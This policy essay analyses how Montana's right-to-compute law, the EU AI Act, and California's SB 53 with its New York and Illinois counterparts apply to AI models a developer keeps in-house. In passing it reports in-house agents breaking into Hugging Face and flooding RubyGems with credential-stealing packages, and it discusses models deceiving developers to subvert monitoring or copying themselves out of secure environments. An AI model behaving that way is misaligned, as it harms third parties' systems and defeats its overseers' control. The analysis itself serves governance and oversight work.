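A Montana ban on using unreleased models would clearly restrict computing, and the known incidents probably would not justify it. A duty to report is different, because a company can keep using its model as before once it files the report. A developer could answer that the Act also covers any "condition" or "test" that restricts use, and that requiring a report before use is a condition. But a report is one of the least restrictive means available, so a register like the one Mill proposed for poisons would have a fair chance of surviving a legal challenge.

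The Act would give the best-known developers little practical help, because it does not override federal law or bind California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based.

### Bills in other states

Gizmodo reports that Montana's text is nearly identical to a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts conservative legislation for states to copy. Other states have considered similar bills, but none of those described here had become law as of the latest available records.

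The New Hampshire House passed a right-to-compute bill on 11 March 2026. The docket for the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026) shows that the Senate sent it for further study on 14 May, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists it as not having become law. An Ohio House committee approved an amended bill on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), but the Ohio House's *House Bill 392* page showed no vote by the full chamber that summer. South Carolina legislators have also introduced a bill.

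Ohio's bill would help developers more than Montana's Act does. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, the bill as introduced would protect "any person's" lawful use, development, deployment or possession of computing resources. That wording avoids the doubt about citizens and expressly includes development.

New Hampshire's bill is the only one of these known to rely on privacy. Its text, reproduced in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026), bases the right to compute partly on the state constitution's right to privacy, as well as on property and expression. None of these legislators has come closer to the private-sphere argument. But the constitutional article concerns an individual's private or personal information, so it applies much more naturally to the files on a family's hard drive than to a company's AI agents.

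### Regulating uses or regulating developers

Most opponents of new AI rules do not rely on privacy. If their argument would work equally well for a model on sale to the public, it does not need the private-sphere idea and gives no particular reason to exempt internal deployment.

Barkley and Chinault, who work on policy at the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology American group, argue that the law should regulate harmful conduct, not computing capacity. They imagine officials telling a family that its home server is too powerful to run without approval. The family has hurt nobody, and the rule applies only because of what the machine could do. They put SB 1047 in the same category. This 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required safety plans from developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing. Barkley and Chinault accept that its sponsors targeted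 the largest developers, but they fear that a first computing threshold makes lower ones easier to pass.

Their argument resembles Mill's and doesn't depend on a private sphere, since it applies equally to released and in-house models. It also doesn't exempt internal deployment, which is itself a use. When Anthropic's staff have Model 2 write code, they are using it, and a legislature that regulated only harmful uses could regulate that use if it harmed someone. Automating AI research makes "use, not development" even harder to apply, because the developer is using one model to develop the next.

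*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, argues that regulating only the uses of AI is not enough, because some of the most worrying risks, such as a model's tendency to deceive people, are likely to arise in training. The people who later use the model can seldom detect such a tendency, let alone correct it, and they may be its victims. Placing duties on users therefore makes little sense as a way to address the risk that a system will blackmail them.

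They also dispute that rules on use are lighter. A 2025 Texas bill would have required impact assessments whenever AI materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. They think a business that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad.

Ball and Ramakrishnan don't want the law to depend on a model's technical features either. A threshold based on training compute, like the one in SB 1047, could miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, was better at coding than many larger ones, though its training probably used far less compute than that threshold. If a rule applied only to models with dangerous tendencies, developers could avoid it by not looking for those tendencies.

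They suggest regulating the company instead, for example by covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general AI research. They compare developers with banks rather than drug manufacturers. Once a drug has left the factory, the manufacturer's actions do not usually make it more dangerous, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. One of their examples is a developer that uses an in-house model to trade on financial markets. The risk would depend on the model as well as the staff, strategies and other systems involved.

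A covered company might have to disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was "training, storing, or deploying". The disclosures would cover Model 2 without anyone having to decide whether it was a product or whether last week's changes had made it a new model.

In their proposal, Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the rules should be, and they say they may disagree with each other about it. Companies could try to stay under the limit by splitting their spending among subsidiaries, though courts have ways of dealing with this in banking and labour law. A more serious weakness is that cheaper models from smaller companies may become dangerous too, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer.

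They also concede that a rule on uses could deal with some of the risk from the trading model, so the two sides are closer on internal deployment than their general positions suggest. Their proposal still has an advantage for in-house systems, because a legislator who regulates uses has to know what they are, and only the developer knows how an unreleased model is used.

### Freedom to experiment

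Barkley and Chinault's other main argument is that people should be able to build and try things without first asking the state for permission, because nobody can predict where an experiment will lead. They mention a Japanese bakery owner who set out to solve a checkout problem and ended up helping cancer patients.

This is a good argument against licences. Two of the cases that worry them are a startup that cannot release software until officials approve it and a university that needs permission to train a model. But a developer that only has to notify an agency can start its experiment whenever it likes, and a $1 billion threshold would exclude almost every startup and university laboratory.

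Someone making this argument needs something like the private sphere only if they also oppose notification or want to excuse experiments that affect other people. They must then assume that an experiment concerns only the people who carry it out, which was untrue of OpenAI's evaluation. The research exemption in the EU's AI Act raises the same question of whom the research affects.

A developer could still object that paperwork slows research even without a permission requirement. It does, and how much depends on what the developer has to write down and how often.

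### What developers would have to disclose

The need to protect trade secrets and security is a stronger objection to reporting. It applies more to in-house models than to released ones, because competitors can buy access to a released model and study it, but may not know that an in-house model exists. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this objection but still favours disclosure.

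They define an internally deployed model differently, as any model that does "privileged" work inside the developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core systems, even if customers can use the same model. Their disclosures would therefore cover Mythos 5 as well as Model 2 when Anthropic uses them for such work.

They sort the information into four categories and consider the risks of each.

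| Category | What the developer would disclose | Main risks | How to reduce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How in-house models compare with public ones; scores on a few tests; the share of in-house computing they use | Competitors learn about research strategy or a coming model, and may speed up their own work; testing is costly | Tell regulators first and publish later; give summaries of computing use; test at major updates or every 90 days |
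| Usage | The tasks; how long models work without human direction; how much of their work on training systems a human expert reviews | Competitors copy working methods; the company attracts criticism | Publish a general summary and give details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other safeguards; how the company has tested them; results of misalignment tests | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to evade the safeguards | Redact public versions; send sensitive documents through secure channels |
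| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff report problems; how the company reviews its rules | Poor practices become public; companies look less closely at themselves, or excuse themselves by pointing to worse competitors | Publish summaries; keep detailed reviews confidential |

Confidential reporting works well against some of these risks. A developer can explain to a regulator how a monitoring system works without revealing it to attackers, provided the regulator's files are secure. Charnock and colleagues also distinguish training methods that shape a model's behaviour, which a developer can usually describe safely, from safeguards such as classifiers (programs that flag forbidden content), whose details could help someone get around them.

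Letting outsiders examine internal systems can also improve security. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its in-house agents. He found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic could then fix.

Embarrassment is harder to deal with, because confidentiality can keep a report of poor safeguards from the public but not from the regulator. Charnock and colleagues admit this and think finding such weaknesses early is in the company's interest. The company may disagree, but wanting to hide poor safeguards from a safety regulator is not a trade-secret argument.

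Under the proposal, companies that find the full list too burdensome would start by reporting four items: what worrying behaviour they watch for and how they would respond, how far their in-house models are ahead of public ones in areas that matter, what safeguards they have, and how much of the change to their training systems a human expert reviews. They would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changes significantly. The proposal does not estimate the cost, though most of it is expected to come from setting up the process.

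The scheme's main weakness is that outsiders may be unable to check what a developer writes. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could be held against them later. That seems optimistic, since a false record can hurt the company only if someone can discover that it is false. Giving outsiders access to the models and logs would help, but it would also increase the security risk.

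None of this requires the idea of a private sphere, because a company can have a legitimate secret about work that affects thousands of outsiders. Such secrecy is a reason to limit who reads the report, as when a chemical manufacturer gives a regulator a confidential formula.

### Large companies and small ones

Another objection is that regulation favours companies that can afford lawyers. Barkley and Chinault raise it against Colorado's AI Act, which they think burdens small businesses just for using software.

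In September 2026, a coalition of more than 25 organizations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, raised a related complaint. The White House had finished a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release but had shown it only to selected companies. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The coalition argued that the secrecy entrenched the biggest developers, and it asked the White House to publish the framework rather than abandon it.

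For internal deployment, a high spending threshold addresses most of this objection, because only the largest companies would have to report. The threshold would have to stay high, and Barkley and Chinault reasonably worry that it might be lowered later. A legislature could write the figure into the statute, so that lowering it would take another vote.

An exemption for in-house use might favour large companies even more, because they can afford to train an expensive model and keep it for their own research, while a smaller competitor probably has to sell access to pay for the training. Critics of right-to-compute laws similarly warn that large corporations could be the main beneficiaries, according to Gizmodo. This objection is about competition, so its strength doesn't depend on whether a developer's activities are private.

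### Laws that already apply

Barkley and Chinault argue that existing law deals with most of the harms people fear from AI. A driver who breaks a traffic rule while following Google Maps is still liable. Under President Biden, four federal agencies said in a joint statement that long-standing laws apply to automated decisions. The four included the Federal Trade Commission and the agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

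They are right that AI has no general immunity. A company that used an in-house model to reject job applicants because of their race would break employment law even if it never sold the model. But existing law fits less well when an agent does something that nobody at the company asked for. The main federal hacking statute generally applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. The driver in the example chose to make the turn, but a prosecutor might find no employee who chose to enter Hugging Face's systems.

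Negligence law does not require intent. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that American developers already have a general duty to take reasonable care, and the owner of a damaged server could sue under it. The owner would have to identify the developer and then show, mostly from the developer's own logs, what a careful developer would have done differently. A lawsuit also usually comes after the damage, so it is a poor safeguard if the damage could be very large.

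Employment law could help if it protected staff who reported a dangerous model. But many whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, and a model can behave alarmingly without anyone breaking the law. Some states have recently added duties aimed at these gaps.

A reporting duty would make existing laws easier to enforce, since a victim or prosecutor could find out which models were running and what they could access. Barkley and Chinault could still argue that this is not worth the burden. But they cannot combine their argument with the private-sphere argument, because theirs relies on hacking, negligence and employment law already applying inside the company.

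## The EU AI Act and models kept in-house

Montana's law protects computing from new rules. The European Union, by contrast, set detailed rules for AI in its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act does not clearly state whether those rules cover a model that only its developer uses.

The Act regulates AI models and AI systems separately. A model is the trained core, and a system is a model plus other components, such as a user interface. The drafters started with systems built for particular purposes. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they added rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch recount this history in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The two sets of rules fit together badly, and most of the doubts about in-house models arise where they meet.

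A company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation for the regulator, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the company must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

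The Act's duties for AI systems depend mostly on what the system is for. A system that screens job applicants is high-risk and brings many duties, but one that helps engineers write code usually brings very few. So even if the Act covers an in-house coding agent, the developer would probably have few duties unless the Act also covers the model inside it.

### "Own use in the Union"

The Act's scope is set out in *Article 2*. Under its first paragraph, the Act applies to:

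- providers (roughly, developers) that place an AI system on the EU market or put it into service in the EU
- providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market
- deployers based in the EU, meaning organizations that use an AI system under their own authority
- providers and deployers based elsewhere, if someone uses the system's output in the EU

It makes no difference where a provider is based, so these rules can bind American developers.

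A developer can put a system into service without having a customer. Article 3(11), reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope*, defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use to a deployer or "for own use in the Union". Pistillo reads this as covering a developer that gives an in-house system to staff in a European office. The Act's definition of an AI system also does not distinguish between outside users and employees. This is the best textual argument for covering internal deployment, and it does not strain the wording. The main doubt is what "in the Union" means when staff in Europe use a model that runs on American servers.

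Pistillo also considers whether giving a model to one's own staff could count as placing it on the market. The Act's definition includes free supply for use "in the course of a commercial activity", and an EU deforestation law extends a similar phrase to use in a trader's own business. Pistillo concedes that few people would say a company had marketed something by giving it to its employees, and adds that this reading would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

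Article 2(1) of the EU AI Act mentions putting *systems* into service, but not *models*. A developer could therefore argue that the duties for models begin only when it places the model on the market. Article 3(63) supports this argument because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

### Recital 97 and purely internal processes

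The reply to that argument is Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act. Under it, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market", so the duties for models also apply. Courts can use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but a recital cannot override them.

Pistillo thinks this is the more persuasive way to bring in-house models under the Act. A model can do little useful work for a developer without tools, computing power and access to code, and adding these makes it part of a system. On this reading, a frontier model would come under the Act around the time staff in Europe began using it for work.

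Pistillo also argues that, under the opposite reading, the Act would perversely cover in-house systems built on narrow models but leave out those built on general-purpose models, which are usually more capable and more dangerous. Pistillo acknowledges a possible answer, which is that some lawyers see the duties for models as a lighter version of those for systems, so lawmakers may have accepted the difference.

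Recital 97 exempts a company from the duties for models when it uses its own model for "purely internal processes", provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for third parties and that people's rights are not affected. A model that only sorts the company's invoices would probably qualify, but one that ranks job applicants would not, because it affects their rights.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. This is the clearest sign that the Commission thinks the Act can apply to a model before it is released outside the company. The Commission's view does not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but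 the Commission will enforce the Act according to that view.

A developer has plenty of room to interpret "essential" narrowly. If a model writes most of the code for a chatbot, the company could argue that the model is useful but not essential, because its engineers could write the code themselves, only more slowly. This would be hard to believe from a company that had reorganized its work around the model, but more plausible if staff only consulted the model now and then.

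This argument may be irrelevant for frontier developers because, under the recital's next sentence, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This could mean that frontier developers can never rely on the exception for purely internal use. It could also refer only to the duties that apply once a model is on the market, in which case the sentence adds very little. The first reading seems better because the sentence directly follows the exception and refers to how harmful these models could be. But under Article 2(1), the obligations still apply only if the developer places the model on the market, and a recital cannot remove that condition.

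### Research with a model and research on a model

Two exemptions could put an in-house model back outside the Act's scope. Article 2(6) concerns research done with a model, and Article 2(8) concerns research on the model itself. The EU did not change the wording of either when it amended the Act in July 2026.

Article 2(6) exempts a system or model only if the developer built it and put it to use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo concludes that the exemption is narrow and cites Recital 25, under which any other system that researchers use remains subject to the Act. Model 2 would qualify only if Anthropic had built it solely for scientific research and everything Anthropic used it for, including coding, counted as scientific research.

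The Act does not define scientific research, but Recital 25 contrasts it with product-oriented research. To distinguish them, Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which also treats the two separately. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product research develops a product or improves a production process, and may take place in a full-scale factory. Pistillo derives two tests from these definitions, the scale of the work and its purpose.

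Applied to AI, these tests would exempt "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the fault. They would probably also exempt small models that researchers build to make a network's workings easier to read. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) also gives the example of Google DeepMind's model of how a fruit fly walks and flies. Work on making training more efficient would count as product-oriented.

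Neither test is entirely satisfactory. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous, yet its purpose is clearly scientific. The purpose of research can also change, as when a new way of training networks starts as a scientific question and becomes the basis of the company's next product. A developer could also cite the EU's data protection law, whose broad concept of scientific research includes technological development and privately funded work. That is a reasonable argument about what "scientific" means, but it does not help the developer if the model also has other uses.

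Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo thinks this covers at least some of the planning, training and fine-tuning, though it is unclear how much. The exemption ends when the developer puts the system into service, even if the only users are its own staff. It never covers testing in real-world conditions.

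In practice, it is hard to say when testing ends. When staff use and evaluate a model at the same time, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Opus 4.6, a regulator would have to decide whether they were testing it or already using it for their work.

### When an in-house model causes an incident

The question became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) notes that, according to OpenAI, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Andrš warns companies not to assume that what stays in-house is outside the Act, and considers the question especially important now that AI systems help to build their successors.

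LawAI is more cautious, calling the Act's application to models deployed only internally "less certain". OpenAI told the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, about the break-in. That report does not show that the Act covers in-house models, because another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released publicly on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI thinks Sol was the more natural reason for a report. Once OpenAI had to report on Sol, it also had to describe what the internal model had done, since an account without the main attacker would be incomplete.

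Another incident might involve only unreleased models. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report the incident.

Even if the Act covers the model, the developer has to report only a "serious incident", which the Act defines to include deaths, serious harm to health, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The drafters wrote this definition for AI systems, and "property" seems to mean physical objects, so a break-in that damages only software might not count. The Commission's guidelines partly fill this gap by adding serious cybersecurity breaches. LawAI argues that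 these include attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, because the guidelines mention a model copying itself out of a secure environment.

This seems the right way to read a duty meant to warn a regulator. But a developer that does not want to report an incident could still dispute whether the Act covers its model and whether the incident was serious.

### What the Code of Practice asks about internal use

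The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Most of the relevant companies have signed it, according to the European Commission. Its chapter on safety and security is more explicit about internal use than the Act, as Pistillo shows. The company that signs it agrees to:

- assess systemic risks throughout the model's life, including development, and continue to develop or use the model only if it finds those risks acceptable
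- describe to the AI Office, in a Model Report, how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models
- list the versions that it sells or uses, with any differences in their safeguards
- outline how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models

The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. These are good questions to ask about an in-house model, especially the question of how safeguards differ, since employees may work with versions that refuse nothing.

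The Code has a weakness here because it helps developers meet their duties under the Act, and so applies only to models that the Act covers. If the Act does not cover Model 2, Anthropic does not have to submit a Model Report on it. If an in-house model had helped to develop or oversee a model sold in the EU, the AI Office might still learn of it from the report on the model sold. But under the Code, that report needs only a high-level description of plans to use other models, which might not name the in-house one.

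The Code's duties during development also seem to favour companies that never intend to sell. According to LawAI, some authors hold that the duties apply from the start of development if a company means to sell the model in the EU, although the Commission cannot enforce them until the launch. If the Act did not cover internal use, a developer that meant to keep the same model in-house for good would have no such duties. The Commission's staff had promised to explain how the duties apply during development, but the law firm Orrick found no significant explanation in the final guidelines (*EU Commission*, 2025).

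### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce risks. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) adds that the Commission can evaluate models before their release and restrict access to them.

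Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model directly if the documents it has received are insufficient, or if a panel of scientists warns of systemic risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can request access to source code and may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. Such an evaluation would reveal far more about an in-house model than a written report. However, the Commission would probably have to show that the Act covers the model before ordering one.

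So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Before the new powers took effect, it called technical discussions with developers "a first tool of choice" and said this would not change in August. In September it confirmed its first formal requests for information, on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the recipients and left out some developers with which it had recently been in close contact. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies.

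It is unclear whether any of the questions concerned in-house models. The Commission appears to have taken no public position on internal deployment beyond its remarks about essential internal processes, and no EU court appears to have ruled on it. Whether the Act covers internal deployment is therefore unsettled, as Pistillo also concluded in May 2026.

### One unreleased model in four settings

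If a company based in California trains a model well above the threshold for systemic risk and does not plan to release it, the Act's effect depends on where people use the model and what they use it for.

**(a) Engineers test it in a California laboratory.** The Act almost certainly does not apply, because nobody has placed the model on the EU market or put it into service in the EU, and nobody there uses its output. Article 2(8) would exempt the testing anyway. The Act might still not apply if the model escaped during a test and damaged a server in France. The rule on real-world testing seems to concern tests that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and a break-in is not obviously a "use" of the model's output. LawAI would like developers to report incidents whenever an internal model has a substantial effect in the EU, but doubts whether the present Act requires this.

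**(b) Staff in Dublin use it as a coding agent.** This is the strongest case for coverage. The company has supplied a system for its own use in the Union under Article 3(11), and its Irish office is a deployer under Article 2(1). The office therefore has to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, a duty that was to ensure that understanding until the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened it in July. More importantly, Recital 97 would treat the model as placed on the market, so the company would have to evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The company could answer that the staff write only in-house tools, which is a purely internal process, but that answer fails if models with systemic risk are "always" subject to the duties.

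**(c) Staff in California use it to improve a product sold in the EU.** The product has to meet whatever rules apply to it, but whether the model is covered is less clear. If the model writes code that runs in the product, the company could hardly call this a purely internal process, though it might deny that the model is essential. The Commission's reading of the exception favours coverage if the model is essential. The developer's best objection is that no one in the EU uses the model itself. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that a model first supplied elsewhere counts as placed on the EU market once someone builds it into a system sold there. Here the product contains only code the model wrote. Article 2(1) does cover foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, and the code could be such output, but that provision mentions only systems,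 not models. A court could decide either way.

**(d) Staff in California use it only to train its successor.** On Pistillo's reading, the exemption for scientific research would not apply if the successor was meant for sale, because making products more capable is product-oriented research. But the lack of an exemption does not bring a model within the Act. Nothing in Article 2(1) clearly applies when there are no European staff, no European users of the model's output and no product yet on sale. This changes, in an example Pistillo gives, if the company shares the research results with staff in the EU who use them. Otherwise the AI Office might first hear of the model when the company sells the successor in Europe and files a Model Report on it. If the successor also stayed in-house, the company could train a third and fourth model without telling the Commission about any of them.

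That last result is hard to defend. Recital 110 of the Act lists models that train other models among the systemic risks, and the Code treats automated AI research as a source of such risk. Yet the Act is least likely to apply to a company that does this work entirely outside Europe and sells nothing that results from it. The EU has an obvious reason to limit its law to activities connected to Europe, but a developer can avoid the Act in case (d) by choosing where its staff work and what it sells, without making the model any safer.

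### Recital 97 and the 1967 Act

Recital 97, like section 1 of the Sexual Offences Act 1967, leaves a general rule in place, exempts private conduct from it, and withdraws the exemption when the conduct reaches outsiders. Under the 1967 Act, two men lost their exemption if a third person was present or if they were in a public lavatory. A developer loses its exemption under Recital 97 if a product for third parties depends on the model or if the model affects people's rights.

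Parliament used a head count and a type of building as rough signs that outsiders might be affected. Recital 97's conditions concern the effects themselves, which makes them fairer and more relevant to harm. They are also less certain, because a developer's lawyer has to guess what a court will consider essential, whereas anyone could count the men in A.D.T.'s videotape.

Recital 97 also has a gap that the 1967 Act did not. Read literally, it could preserve an exemption for a developer whose model had done real damage, whereas the 1967 Act withdrew its exemption even from some men who had harmed nobody. The outsiders Recital 97 mentions are customers and natural persons, meaning human beings as opposed to companies. If an in-house agent broke into the server of a company such as Hugging Face and reached no personal data, it might affect no customer and no natural person's rights, and the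 developer could still claim that its processes were purely internal.

The sentence about systemic risk would close this gap for the most capable models if courts gave "always" its full force. It would then resemble the 1967 clause on merchant ships, which denied the exemption to a whole class of people however private their conduct was. Parliament had no good reason to treat two sailors that way, whereas the EU's reason, that these models could do great harm, at least concerns people outside the company.

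A developer could fairly cite Recital 97 as evidence that European lawmakers accept something like a private sphere for in-house AI. But lawmakers attached conditions about outsiders to this exception, and the Act does not clearly require a company to tell anyone when it relies on it.

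## State laws on internal use in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois cover internal use in the text of their statutes, whereas the EU's Act leaves its reach over in-house models mostly to a recital and the courts. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy much of it almost word for word.

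### Whom SB 53 covers

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including their affiliates', was more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

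Coverage under the law thus depends on both the model and the company. The legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies might also become dangerous and need further legislation.

SB 53 defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, unless this is mainly for development or evaluation. When a developer deploys a new model, it must publish a transparency report that includes the model's intended uses and, if the developer is a large one, summaries of its risk assessments. A model that only staff use does not need a transparency report, because it is not deployed in this sense. Without the separate duties that the legislature added for internal use, developers would have had something close to a private sphere.

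### The duties on internal use

Every large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also describe how the company secures unreleased weights and how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

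Catastrophic risk here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. Automating AI research is not on this list, so a developer has to consider it only if it might lead to one of these behaviors.

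The state chooses the topics the framework must cover, and the developer writes the content, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes worrying. The framework is therefore partly an external rule and partly a company policy. A developer can relax a threshold, but it must publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days, and the state can penalize it for breaking the version in force.

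SB 53 does not define "internal use". Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) suggests it may mean updates or modifications of a model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) takes it to mean use by the company's own employees. This second reading fits the text better because the framework clause presents extensive internal use as an alternative to deployment.

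The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the office. Only officials who need to know may read them, and they are exempt from disclosure under the state's public records law.

The legislature considered requiring public disclosure of in-house risk assessments, but late amendments replaced this with the confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. California treats catastrophic risk from in-house AI as the government's business, but the public learns about it only through the framework and whatever the company volunteers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* disclosed more about Model 2 than SB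 53 alone requires for a model that is never deployed.

### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, and 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's reporting form must ask whether the incident was associated with internal use. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury
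- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can happen without anyone suffering harm, and it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. If an in-house agent broke into a stranger's server and did $10 million of damage to data, without physically hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the company could probably say it had nothing to report. SB 53 counts damage to intangible property, but $10 million is far below the $1 billion threshold. A legislator who takes the harm principle seriously should find this unsatisfactory, because the server's owner has suffered the kind of injury that takes conduct out of the private sphere.

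SB 53 also protects covered employees who warn the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this but does not have to show that anyone broke a law, which fills a gap in older whistleblower statutes. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. If an employee proves that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

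However, the covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This is a serious weakness because it protects so few of the staff who might notice a problem. An engineer who works with a model all day and sees it do something alarming probably falls outside the definition, but could still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation. Late amendments also excluded contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that the amendments weakened the safeguards critics had wanted.

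Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and only large developers are liable for them. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The EU can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its turnover.

### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text uses California's definitions and framework duties with few changes (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

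Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it was the first state to require developers to hire independent auditors. Skadden also says New York's law has a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, but the amended text contains no such test. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in 2027, and the framework and audit duties in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no separate start date for the duties to send summaries and report incidents, so they presumably also begin in January 2027.

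| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Summaries of in-house risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
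| Ordinary deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes, for safety staff | None | Yes, for safety staff |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

To register, a large developer files a statement of its names, offices, main owners and contacts. It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without one, and each day without a filing can cost it $1,000. The statement does not have to list the developer's models.

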